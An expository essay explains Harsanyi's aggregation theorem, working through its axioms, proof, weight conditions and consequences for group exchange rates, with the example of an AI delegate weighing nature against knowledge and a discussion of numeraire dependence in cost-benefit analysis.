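# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as a basis for a group's value trade-offs

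## The question and the ideas it needs

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about groups whose members want different things. If the members' preferences and the group's preferences meet certain conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Suppose a community values both nature and knowledge, but its members would trade one for the other at different rates. The community appoints an AI system as its delegate, an agent that bargains and decides for everyone. Outsiders offer the delegate deals that bring more of one value and less of the other, and it must accept or refuse each one. To decide, it needs a rate at which the group as a whole will give up one value for the other, or some other rule. Harsanyi's theorem seems to justify using a weighted average of the members' own rates, and the essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation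 Theorem and what it means for CEV* already applies the theorem to an AI that must combine everyone's preferences. The question here is whether the theorem really justifies a delegate in using that average.

### Ana and Ben

Two members are enough to show the difficulty. Ana's utility is 4N + K and Ben's is N + 4K, where N is the units of nature preserved and K is the units of knowledge gained. For now, a utility is just a score, and each person prefers the outcome that scores higher on their own utility.

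An exchange rate is how many units of one value (here knowledge) a person or group would give up for one more unit of another (here nature). One more unit of nature raises Ana's score by 4, and each unit of knowledge she gives up lowers it by 1. She breaks even when she gives up 4 units of knowledge for one unit of nature, so her exchange rate is 4. Ben gains 1 from a unit of nature and loses 4 for each unit of knowledge he gives up, so his rate is 1/4. In general, the rate is the utility of one more unit of nature divided by the utility of one more unit of knowledge. Ana's and Ben's rates stay the same however much they already have, because their formulas are simple sums. A real person's rate would probably shift as one of the values grew scarce.

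If an outsider asks for more than 4 units of knowledge in exchange for a unit of nature, Ana and Ben both refuse. If the outsider asks for less than 1/4 of a unit, they both accept. In between, they disagree. For example, if the outsider asks for 2 units, Ana gains 4 − 2 = 2 from the trade while Ben loses 8 − 1 = 7.

The delegate could refuse whatever any member opposes, but the group would then miss some deals that together benefit everyone. Suppose a forest deal gains 3 units of nature and loses 2 of knowledge, while a telescope deal gains 3 units of knowledge and loses 2 of nature. Ben would veto the forest deal because it would leave him worse off by 5, and Ana would veto the telescope deal because it would leave her worse off by 5. Yet the two deals together would add one unit of nature and one of knowledge, and both members want more of each. A delegate with a single exchange rate anywhere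 between 2/3 and 3/2 would accept both deals. A group rate is therefore useful, but many rates would work, and Ana would prefer a higher one than Ben would.

John Harsanyi (1920–2000) was an economist who also worked on game theory and bargaining. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he opposed the view that social welfare could be any function that rises with each individual's utility. He wanted the theorem to give the utilitarian sum a modern foundation in people's preferences. The theorem does not use his separate impartial-observer argument, which is about what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society.

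### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Many real deals are lotteries. For example, a promise to protect a forest might yield ten units of nature if the other side keeps it and none otherwise. The probabilities come with the lottery, so everyone uses the same ones. Economists call this situation "risk" and reserve "uncertainty" for cases like a horse race, where people must supply their own probabilities and may differ (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*).

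Ana's choices between lotteries also reveal her attitude to risk, which her exchange rate does not determine. If her utility were the square root of 4N + K, she would rank all sure outcomes exactly as before and her rate would still be 4, but she would rank some gambles differently. With 4N + K, she is indifferent between ten units of nature for certain and an even chance of twenty or none, whereas with the square root she prefers the certain ten.

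In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for preferences of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses each with everyday examples.

Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, preferring one or finding them equally good. An investor can usually do this with two portfolios. It is much harder to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Comparing nature with knowledge may be closer to the hard case, and some member of the community may have no rate at which they would trade one for the other. Many philosophers deny that rational preferences must be complete. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) proved a version of the theorem that does not require completeness, in which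 a set of utility functions may replace the group's single one.

Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer can break this rule by preferring B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. The usual argument against such preferences is that he can lose money for nothing. He swaps A for B and B for C, then pays a little to swap C for A, and ends up with the car he started with and less money.

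Continuity requires that if a person ranks outcome B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, and so accept a small chance of death for ten dollars, even though that trade sounds wrong to them when described as a gamble.

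Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them a person prefers. Someone who prefers a weekend in the mountains to one by the sea should also prefer a coin toss between the mountains and staying home to one between the sea and home. The chance of staying home is the same in both, so it should not affect the preference.

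Plausible as this is, the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people break the axiom without seeming irrational. In the encyclopedia's version, one ticket out of a hundred decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

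Many people choose Lottery 2 over Lottery 1 because it guarantees $2,400, and Lottery 3 over Lottery 4 because either of those could leave them with nothing. But tickets 35–100 pay the same in Lotteries 1 and 2, and the same in Lotteries 3 and 4. Without those tickets, Lottery 1 is identical to Lottery 3, and Lottery 2 is identical to Lottery 4, so independence rules out this pair of choices.

Harsanyi thought continuity almost trivial and treated independence as the decisive axiom. He granted that people do not always obey the axioms, for instance because they enjoy danger. In such cases he was willing to use the preferences they would have with perfect information and careful reasoning. This is a large step for a delegate, which would then be acting on preferences the members do not actually have. The theorem also requires the group's preferences to satisfy all four axioms, and a defence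 of the axioms for individuals does not automatically cover groups.

### Building a utility scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies the four axioms ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function. This average is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is called a VNM utility, and the preferences are called expected-utility preferences.

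A few questions about gambles are enough to construct a utility function. We assign utility 0 to a bad outcome, such as no gain at all, and utility 1 to a good one, such as ten units each of nature and knowledge. Ana is then asked what chance of the good outcome, with the bad one otherwise, would be exactly as good to her as having ten units of nature alone for certain. She answers 80 percent, so ten units of nature alone have a utility of 0.8. For ten units of knowledge alone she answers 20 percent, so their utility is 0.2. Ben answers 20 percent for nature and 80 percent for knowledge.

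Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why averages of these numbers then rank lotteries correctly. Suppose Ana is offered an even chance of ten units of nature or ten units of knowledge. By independence, she can replace each prize with the gamble she finds equally good. Her chance of the good outcome is then half of 80 percent plus half of 20 percent, which is 50 percent. The utility of the lottery is therefore 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2.

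The choice of 0 and 1 for the two endpoints was arbitrary. On a scale from 0 to 50, Ana's answers would have produced 40 and 10, the values that 4N + K gives. If u is a VNM utility, then au + b describes the same preferences for any positive number a and any number b.

Temperature scales work the same way. A Fahrenheit temperature is the Celsius temperature multiplied by 1.8, plus 32. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. But the rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20 on either scale.

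### What the numbers mean

For one person, then, ratios of utility differences are meaningful. Going from nothing to ten units of nature is four times as large a step for Ana as going from there to ten units of both values, whichever scale she uses. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008 edition) explains how to compare two such steps using even-chance gambles. Ana prefers ten units of nature for certain to a coin toss between ten units of both values and nothing, so the step up to ten units of nature is the larger one. Her exchange rate does not depend on the scale either, since 40N + 10K still gives 4.

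Preferences alone don't show how much something matters to one person compared with another. Ana's 4N + K and Ben's N + 4K don't mean that nature matters four times as much to Ana as to Ben, because 100N + 400K describes Ben's preferences just as well, and on that scale nature would seem to matter far more to him than to Ana. Even if two people ranked every lottery identically, their preferences would not put them on a common scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two travellers both rank a holiday in Cardiff first, but one might find it a dream come true and the other merely the best of a bad lot.

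This matters when a delegate adds the members' utilities. If a trade gives up 2 units of knowledge for one of nature, Ana gains 2 and Ben loses 7, so the total is −5 and the delegate refuses. If Ana's utility is instead written as 40N + 10K, she gains 20, so the total is +13 and the delegate accepts, although neither member's preferences have changed.

To choose between these sums, the delegate needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of whether a change matters more to one person than another change matters to someone else. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that VNM utilities provide no basis for this comparison, because each person's utilities come from that person's ranking alone. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were possible. People attempt them whenever they wonder which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket.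 But he accepted that nobody can add different people's utilities without first putting them in the same units.

### When the members agree

One more condition, ex ante Pareto, requires the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences between lotteries. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto and comes in three forms.

Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, notes that this was the only condition linking the group's preferences to its members' in Harsanyi's original theorem. Suppose Ana and Ben are each indifferent between getting five units of each value for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of ten units of each and a 50% chance of nothing. The group must then be indifferent too, so it cannot choose to be more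 cautious than its members.

Under weak Pareto, if every member strictly prefers one lottery to another, the group must too. Under strong Pareto, if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must too, and if at least one member also strictly prefers it, so must the group. Suppose a seller offers one unit of nature for exactly 1/4 of a unit of knowledge, and Ben is indifferent while Ana is in favour. The delegate must accept under strong Pareto but may refuse under weak Pareto.

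"Ex ante" means that the condition applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. Suppose a coin toss decides between the forest deal, which gives Ana a gain of 10 and Ben a loss of 5, and the telescope deal, which does the reverse. Both prefer the toss to no deal, so under either weak or strong Pareto the group must prefer it too, even though one of them is bound to lose. An ex post condition, which looks only at the members' preferences between final outcomes, would not require this, because Ben opposes the forest deal and Ana opposes the telescope deal.

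## Harsanyi's theorem and why it holds

Suppose Ana and Ben's delegate must assign a group utility to four outcomes. It has settled on the first three.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten units of nature | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Ten units of knowledge | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Ten units of each | 50 | 50 | ? |

If the group's preferences satisfy the four axioms and Pareto indifference, the number in the last cell has to be 150. The delegate can't put 200 there, even if it thinks a community with both forests and telescopes has something more than the two separately.

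Two coin tosses show why. A toss between getting ten units of nature and getting ten units of knowledge gives Ana and Ben an average utility of 25 each. A toss between getting ten units of each and getting nothing does too. Ana and Ben are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. The first toss is worth (60 + 90)/2 = 75 to the group. The second must also be worth 75, so ten units of each must be worth 150.

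With 150 filled in, the group's column equals Ana's column plus twice Ben's. The delegate's other commitments required it to add utilities this way, even though it did not set out to.

### The statement

Take a finite set of outcomes, all the lotteries over them, and a fixed set of n members. Write uᵢ(p) for member i's average utility from lottery p, and W(p) for the group's. The theorem has three premises:

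- Each member has expected-utility preferences, with VNM utility uᵢ.
- The group has expected-utility preferences over the same lotteries, with VNM utility W.
- Pareto indifference holds, so W(p) = W(q) whenever uᵢ(p) = uᵢ(q) for every member.

It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁u₁(p) + a₂u₂(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b.

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights. The constant b does not affect how the group ranks lotteries. The converse also holds. If W has this form, it satisfies Pareto indifference, because the sum stays the same when every member's utility stays the same.

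A member's weight has meaning only once the unit of that member's utility is fixed. If Ana's utility is rewritten as 40N + 10K, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was and the group's decisions stay the same. The theorem also covers only one set of preferences at a time. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) describe it as relating a given group utility to given individual utilities, so it does not require the delegate to keep the same weights if Ana's preferences change. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi did not identify the weights.

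### The proof

The philosopher John Broome, quoted by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, said that the additive form "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion", but a picture makes it easier to see.

The first step is to replace each lottery with the list of the members' average utilities. Both coin tosses above become (25, 25). If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too, and W has the same value for both. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list, and we can write W(p) = F(u₁(p), …, uₙ(p)) for some still unknown function F.

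Next, mix two lotteries, with probability t of getting p and 1 − t of getting q. VNM utilities are averages, so each member's utility for the mixture is t·uᵢ(p) + (1 − t)·uᵢ(q). In other words, mixing the lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportion. The group's utility is a VNM utility too, so its value for the mixture is t·W(p) + (1 − t)·W(q). Putting these together, for any two lists x and y that some lottery produces,

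F(tx + (1 − t)y) = tF(x) + (1 − t)F(y).

The remaining step is to show that a function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, relies on this as a general fact about convex sets, which contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. For a group of two members, a little geometry is enough to prove it.

Each list can be plotted as a point on a map, with Ana's utility running east and Ben's running north. F gives the height of a surface above the map. According to the equation, the surface is straight above every segment between two attainable points. If three attainable points do not lie on one line, exactly one plane passes through the surface above all three. Any point in the triangle between them is a mixture of the three, so the surface lies on the plane throughout the triangle. Any attainable point outside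 the triangle can be joined by a segment to a point in the triangle's interior. The surface is straight above this segment and lies on the plane along the part inside the triangle, so it lies on the plane along the rest.

The surface is therefore a plane, so its height above the point (x₁, x₂) is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b. If all the attainable points lie on one line, two of them determine the heights of the rest, but many planes fit those heights. With n members, the same argument works in more dimensions, using up to n + 1 points.

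In the example, the attainable points fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (40, 10), (10, 40) and (50, 50). Three corners determine the plane, so the delegate could choose three of its numbers freely but not the fourth.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a shorter proof, by contradiction. Suppose the group's utility is not a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. Then even the best-fitting sum of this form leaves a remainder, and we can shift probability between outcomes in the direction of that remainder. This shift raises the group's expected utility without changing any member's.

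If the delegate insists on 200, for example, we can start with a 25 percent chance of each of the four outcomes. We then raise the chances of "nothing" and "ten units of each" by one percentage point each and lower the other two by the same amount. Ana's average changes by 0.01 × (0 − 40 − 10 + 50) = 0, and so does Ben's. The group's rises by 0.01 × (0 − 60 − 90 + 200) = 0.5, which violates Pareto indifference.

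### A rule that multiplies utilities

A group might prefer to multiply its members' utilities, because a product favors balanced outcomes. Suppose a group has two members, each with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. An outcome that gives each of them 0.5 has a product of 0.25, while an outcome that gives one of them 1 and the other 0 has a product of 0.

Suppose the group ranks lotteries by the average of this product. Its preferences then satisfy all four axioms, since it maximises the average of a number attached to each outcome. Suppose it must choose between a sure outcome of (0.4, 0.4) and an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The sure outcome has a product of 0.16 and the gamble has an average product of 0, so the group takes the sure outcome. But both members prefer the gamble, which gives each of them an average of 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the group's choice violates weak Pareto.

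The group also violates Pareto indifference. If the sure outcome were (0.5, 0.5), both members would be indifferent between it and the gamble, but the group would value the sure outcome at 0.25 and the gamble at 0. The first step of the proof fails for such a group, because the members' averages do not determine the group's utility. Some people will think the group is right to avoid a gamble that is certain to leave one member with nothing, and a later section considers their reasons.

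The group could instead average each member's utility first and then multiply the averages. The gamble then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than 0.16, so the group agrees with its members. But the group now violates independence, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0, but a coin toss between them scores 0.25.

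*Harsanyi's trick*, an essay on the theorem, objects that the argument draws a strong conclusion from assumptions that look like mere conventions. It applies the same reasoning to holidays whose value depends on their remoteness and duration. The essay defines the remoteness and duration of a lottery between two holidays as the averages of theirs. It assumes that the lottery's value depends only on these two averages, and that this value is the average of the two holidays' values. A holiday's value must then be a weighted sum of its remoteness and duration. This means that each extra mile can't add less value than the last, and a long stay can't matter more when the destination is far away. That conclusion is absurd, because nobody's taste in holidays has to work like that.

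The comparison is less damaging than it seems. A lottery's remoteness is an average only by convention, but Ana's utility for a lottery is an average because of how she ranks lotteries, provided she satisfies the axioms. The essay is right, though, that Pareto indifference is a much stronger assumption than it looks, because it covers lotteries as well as sure outcomes. If it covered only sure outcomes, the group could multiply its members' utilities, since doing so never goes against a unanimous preference among those outcomes. Anyone who wants to reject the theorem's conclusion while keeping the four axioms for the group has to explain why unanimity should count for less when the members are choosing between gambles.

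### The signs of the weights

So far a weight could be any number, including a negative one. Hänni notes that Pareto indifference holds even if the group's utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities. Such a group is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are, but it opposes everything they both want. Harsanyi remarked in a note to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that he would need a further postulate to exclude negative weights. The other Pareto conditions can exclude them.

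| Condition on the group | What follows about the weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | They can have any sign |
| Weak Pareto, if all members strictly prefer some lottery to another | We can choose them so that none is negative and at least one is positive |
| Strong Pareto | We can choose them so that all are positive |

Weak Pareto excludes negative weights. Suppose the delegate gives Ana a weight of −1 and Ben a weight of 2, and an outsider offers 4 units of nature for 0.9 units of knowledge. Ana gains 16 − 0.9 = 15.1 and Ben gains 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so both favour the deal. But the group's utility changes by −15.1 + 0.8 = −14.3, so the delegate refuses, violating weak Pareto. For any negative weight on Ana, there is a similar deal in which Ben's gain is too small to offset the loss in group utility from Ana's gain.

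This test allows a weight of zero. If the group adopts Ben's utility as its own, it accepts every deal that both members strictly prefer, because Ben prefers it. Strong Pareto rules out zero weights. When a seller offers one unit of nature for exactly 1/4 of a unit of knowledge, Ben is indifferent and Ana gains 3.75. The group's utility changes by 3.75 times Ana's weight, and strong Pareto requires this change to be an improvement, so her weight must be positive.

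Weak Pareto has its own weakness, because it doesn't constrain a group whose members never all strictly prefer the same option. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) give an example in *A note on affine aggregation*, slightly relabelled here. One member wants as much nature as possible, another wants as little as possible, and the group cares only about knowledge. The two members never strictly prefer the same deal, so the group can't violate weak Pareto. Yet its utility, K, is not a weighted sum of the members' utilities, N and −N.

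De Meyer and Mongin therefore add a condition of minimum agreement, which requires at least one pair of lotteries where every member strictly prefers the first to the second. Ana and Ben meet it, since both prefer ten units of each value to nothing. A large community might not, because one member who doesn't care about any of the outcomes is enough to break the condition, as are two members with exactly opposite preferences.

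Adding Pareto indifference to weak Pareto restores the weighted sum, but some weights may still be negative. In a second example from De Meyer and Mongin, relabelled in the same way, the group wants more nature, one member wants less, and the other is indifferent to everything. The group satisfies both conditions, but the weight on the member who wants less nature has to be negative. Strong Pareto needs no side condition, because it includes Pareto indifference and also requires the group to prefer an option when one member gains and nobody loses.

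These arguments about Ana and Ben use deals that benefit one of them while leaving the other's utility almost or exactly unchanged. Other groups may have no such deals, but De Meyer and Mongin give a geometric proof that covers every case. For each pair of lotteries, they list how much the group and each member would gain by moving from one to the other. Strong Pareto rules out some lists, such as one in which a member gains, nobody loses, and the group does not gain. De Meyer and Mongin show that some plane contains every list that actually occurs and has all the ruled-out lists on one side. The tilt of this plane gives the weights, which are positive because of where the ruled-out lists lie.

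### When the weights are unique

We can choose the weights in the table because several sets of weights may describe the same group. A condition called independent prospects narrows the choice. It holds when, for each member, there are two lotteries between which that member has a preference while everyone else is indifferent. Under this condition, and given a fixed scale for each member's utility, the weights are unique up to multiplying all of them by the same number, as Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

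Ana and Ben satisfy the condition. Ben is indifferent between 4 units of nature and 1 unit of knowledge, while Ana strongly prefers the nature. Ana is indifferent between 1 unit of nature and 4 units of knowledge, while Ben strongly prefers the knowledge.

Now let Cara join, with utility N + K. Her utility is one fifth of the sum of Ana's and Ben's, so she is indifferent whenever both of them are. Suppose the group's utility is 5N + 5K. Several sets of weights for Ana, Ben and Cara, in that order, give this total: 1, 1 and 0; 0, 0 and 5; 1/2, 1/2 and 5/2; and even 2, 2 and −5. All four sets lead to the same decision about every lottery, and this group satisfies strong Pareto. Strong Pareto guarantees only that at least one set of weights is all positive, as the third is here.

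As with Cara, the weights of three or more members are never unique when only two values are at stake and every member's utility is a simple sum like Ana's or Ben's. We can infer from a delegate's choices the utility function it is maximising for the community, but not how much weight it gives to Cara.

Harsanyi's own proof had a gap here. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, he assumed independent prospects without saying so, so his proof did not cover a group like Ana, Ben and Cara. Domotor in 1979 and Border in 1981 showed that the theorem is true without this assumption. Fishburn proved in 1984 that the weights need not be negative if the group finds a lottery at least as good whenever every member does. Hammond published a simpler proof in 1992, which inspired Hänni's. Weymark worked out the consequences of weak and strong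 Pareto in the early 1990s for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and De Meyer and Mongin extended these results to infinite sets with their geometric argument. After so many proofs, nobody seriously disputes the mathematics, and the debate is about the premises.

### When the group respects unanimity only approximately

A real delegate will probably not satisfy a Pareto condition perfectly, because it has to estimate what its members want and may sometimes settle for an option slightly worse than the best. If a tiny violation could make the group's utility very different from any weighted sum of the members' utilities, the theorem would have little practical use.

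Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that this cannot happen. He starts from the condition Fishburn used, which economists call semistrong Pareto, and loosens it by a number ε (epsilon). Whenever every member finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, the group's utility must satisfy

W(p) ≥ W(q) − ε.

The group may therefore prefer q to p against its members' shared view, but only by ε or less. Nascimento shows that a group meets this condition exactly when there are non-negative weights and a constant such that the weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus the constant, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. When ε is 0, this is Harsanyi's theorem with non-negative weights. A similar result holds for Pareto indifference, with weights of any sign.

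One direction is easy to check. Suppose W is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum S with non-negative weights, and every member finds p at least as good as q. Then S(p) is at least S(q). At worst, W(p) is ε/2 below S(p) and W(q) is ε/2 above S(q), so W(p) falls short of W(q) by at most ε. The other direction is harder, and Nascimento proves it with a version of the minimax theorem, a result best known from game theory.

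When there are finitely many outcomes, he also shows that the greatest distance between the group's utility and the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the group's worst violation. Suppose the delegate from the start of this section gives ten units of each value a utility of 160 instead of 150, as a small bonus for having both. The delegate then values the coin toss between "ten units of each" and "nothing" at 80, and the toss between nature and knowledge at 75, although Ana and Ben are each indifferent between the two tosses. This gap of 5 is the delegate's worst violation, so some weighted sum must come within 2.5 of its utility for every outcome. Weights of 1.1 for Ana and 2.1 for Ben, with a constant of −2.5, achieve this.

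| Outcome | Group's utility | Nearest weighted sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ten units of nature | 60 | 62.5 | −2.5 |
| Ten units of knowledge | 90 | 92.5 | −2.5 |
| Ten units of each | 160 | 157.5 | 2.5 |

An error of 2.5 is less than 2 percent of the group's range, so for most purposes this delegate is adding utilities. The group that maximises the average product is much further from doing so. If the possible outcomes are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its worst violation is 0.5, and the nearest weighted sum is off by 0.25, or 25 percent of the group's range.

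ε has to be judged relative to this range, because multiplying the group's utility by ten also multiplies ε by ten without changing any decision. If ε is as large as the gap between the group's best and worst outcomes, the condition excludes nothing.

A delegate that is close to a weighted sum can still rank two options differently from it when they are nearly tied. In the example, the delegate's error is up to 2.5 on each option, so it could reverse the weighted sum's ranking of two lotteries that differ by less than 5. Nascimento's result assumes that the group satisfies the four axioms exactly and loosens only the Pareto condition. He mentions a related 2020 finding by McCarthy and colleagues that some groups violating both independence and Pareto still resemble a weighted sum locally, if their preferences are smooth enough.

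Approximate unanimity protects individual members less than exact unanimity does. Suppose the delegate ignores Ana and maximises Ben's utility. Exact strong Pareto forbids this, because the delegate would be indifferent to a deal that helps Ana and leaves Ben's utility unchanged. The loosened version only requires that the group's utility for such a deal not be lower than its utility for the alternative by ε or more. An indifferent delegate meets this requirement for any ε above zero. The loosened version therefore lets the delegate give Ana no weight at all, whereas exact strong Pareto requires a positive weight, though it can be tiny.

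## What a weighted sum implies for exchange rates

If the delegate accepts the theorem and has chosen weights for Ana and Ben, its utility for the community is a weighted sum of their utilities. It can calculate the community's exchange rate from that sum.

Write member i's utility as aᵢN + bᵢK and that member's weight as wᵢ. One more unit of nature adds w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ to the group's utility, and one more unit of knowledge adds w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ. The group's rate R is the first sum divided by the second:

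R = (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ).

If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1, the group's utility is 5N + 5K and its rate is 1.

This rate is an average of the members' rates. Member i's own rate is rᵢ = aᵢ/bᵢ, so we can replace aᵢ with bᵢrᵢ:

R = (w₁b₁r₁ + … + wₙbₙrₙ) / (w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ).

Each member's rate is averaged in proportion to wᵢbᵢ, the member's weight times the utility they get from a unit of knowledge. This is 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben, so Ana's share in the average is one fifth and Ben's is four fifths. The average rate is 1/5 × 4 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 1. Equal weights on the utilities therefore don't give the members equal shares in the average rate.

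Like the weights, the shares depend on the units of the members' utilities. If we write Ana's utility as 40N + 10K and leave both weights at 1, her share rises to 10/14 and the group's rate rises to 41/14, or about 2.93.

### Averaging the rates directly

We have stated these rates in units of knowledge, which makes knowledge the numeraire. If we use nature as the numeraire instead, Ana's rate is 1/4 of a unit of nature for a unit of knowledge, and Ben's is 4. Each member's share in the average is now proportional to wᵢaᵢ, so Ana's share is 4/5 and Ben's is 1/5. The group rate is 4/5 × 1/4 + 1/5 × 4 = 1, the same as before. The weighted sum gives the same answer in either numeraire only because the shares change.

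Suppose a delegate skips the utilities, asks each member for an exchange rate and takes the ordinary mean. A donor then offers the community ten units in any mix of nature and knowledge.

| Method | Knowledge given up for one unit of nature | How the delegate uses the ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the utilities as given | 1 | Any mix is equally good |
| Mean of the rates in knowledge | 2.125 | Ten units of nature |
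| Mean of the rates in nature, then inverted | About 0.47 | Ten units of knowledge |

In the second row, Ana gets a utility of 40 and Ben gets 10, while in the third row Ana gets 10 and Ben gets 40. Ana and Ben want the same things in both rows. The delegate has only changed its question from "How much knowledge would you give up for a unit of nature?" to "How much nature would you give up for a unit of knowledge?"

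Each mean is equivalent to a particular weighted sum. With equal shares and knowledge as the numeraire, the weights are 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, which gives 17N + 8K and a rate of 17/8. With nature as the numeraire, the weights are 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben, which gives 8N + 17K. So taking the mean in knowledge assumes that a unit of knowledge matters equally to both members, and taking it in nature assumes the same about a unit of nature. The members' preferences don't support either of these interpersonal comparisons over the other.

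Economists have argued about the same problem in cost-benefit analysis, where analysts often add up what people would pay for a public project. Brekke (1993), in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?*, uses an example much like Ana and Ben. A materialist's utility is 100Y + E and an environmentalist's is Y + 100E, where Y is the person's own money and E is environmental quality. A project costs each of them one unit of money and improves the environment by one unit. Measured in money, the materialist loses 0.99 and the environmentalist gains 99, an average gain of about 49. Measured in environmental units, the materialist loses 99 and the environmentalist gains 0.99, an average loss of about 49. The project fails in environmental units even if 99 percent of the population are environmentalists, and it passes in money even if only 1 percent are.

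Environmentalists have less influence on the total when the analyst measures everything in environmental quality, because people who care less about the unit of measurement (the numeraire) need more of it to express the same strength of preference. Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, concludes that using money as the numeraire systematically favours those who value money least.

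The difference can be large in practice. Brekke reanalysed a survey in which 1,852 people said they would pay an average of 685 kroner to halve emissions from cars. He assumed that the environmental improvement, rather than a krone, mattered equally to everyone, and that everyone would pay the same amount. Under these assumptions, the project was worth only 31 kroner per person. He had to treat answers of zero as small positive amounts, because a single true zero would have reduced the figure to zero. Nyborg and Medin made a similar change in seven valuation studies, and the total benefits also changed dramatically.

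Two economists replied to Brekke's 1997 paper. Drèze (1998), in *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis*, took the result as one more reason to stop adding up unweighted benefits. Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, argued that a properly conducted analysis gives the same answer in any numeraire, but conceded that nobody can observe the weights it needs. The example of Ana and Ben supports both replies. Once the delegate fixes the weights on their utilities, the rate is 1 whichever numeraire it uses. A delegate without weights can't avoid the need for them by averaging rates, because its choice of numeraire then sets the weights.

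### The two-envelopes problem

The same difficulty arises when one person is torn between moral views. It is known as a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one, and reason that the other is equally likely to contain twice or half as much. On average that is 1.25 times what you have, so you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

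Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives a moral version. You can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. You think there is a 50% chance that an elephant's pain matters as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that it matters a quarter as much. Compared with helping the human, helping both elephants is worth either 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25, so you should help the elephants. Compared with helping the elephants, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human. The two moral views correspond to Ana and Ben, and the human and the elephants are the two possible numeraires.

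The essay distinguishes this case from uncertainty about facts. Suppose you are sure that value depends on a certain kind of brain activity, which you have measured in humans but not in elephants. You then have a single utility function and know the human's value, so it is correct to average in human units and help the elephants. If you are unsure which moral view to hold, you have two utility functions with no common scale. Reducing Suffering concludes that this is another form of the problem of interpersonal comparison. The essay instead favors imagining the views as factions that bargain and divide the resources between them.

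Some still defend comparisons between species despite this problem. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* accepts that some ways of averaging are inappropriate, but argues that the Moral Weights Project, which produces welfare estimates for different animals, does not use them. This kind of defence needs a unit that is the same size on every view being averaged. For Ana and Ben, the unit would have to be something that matters equally to both.

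### The geometric mean and the median

Some averages, such as the geometric mean, don't depend on the numeraire. To find the geometric mean of two rates, we multiply them and take the square root. For Ana and Ben, this is √(4 × 1/4) = 1. With nature as the numeraire, we again get √(1/4 × 4) = 1. In general, inverting every rate inverts their geometric mean, so the delegate reaches the same decisions in either numeraire.

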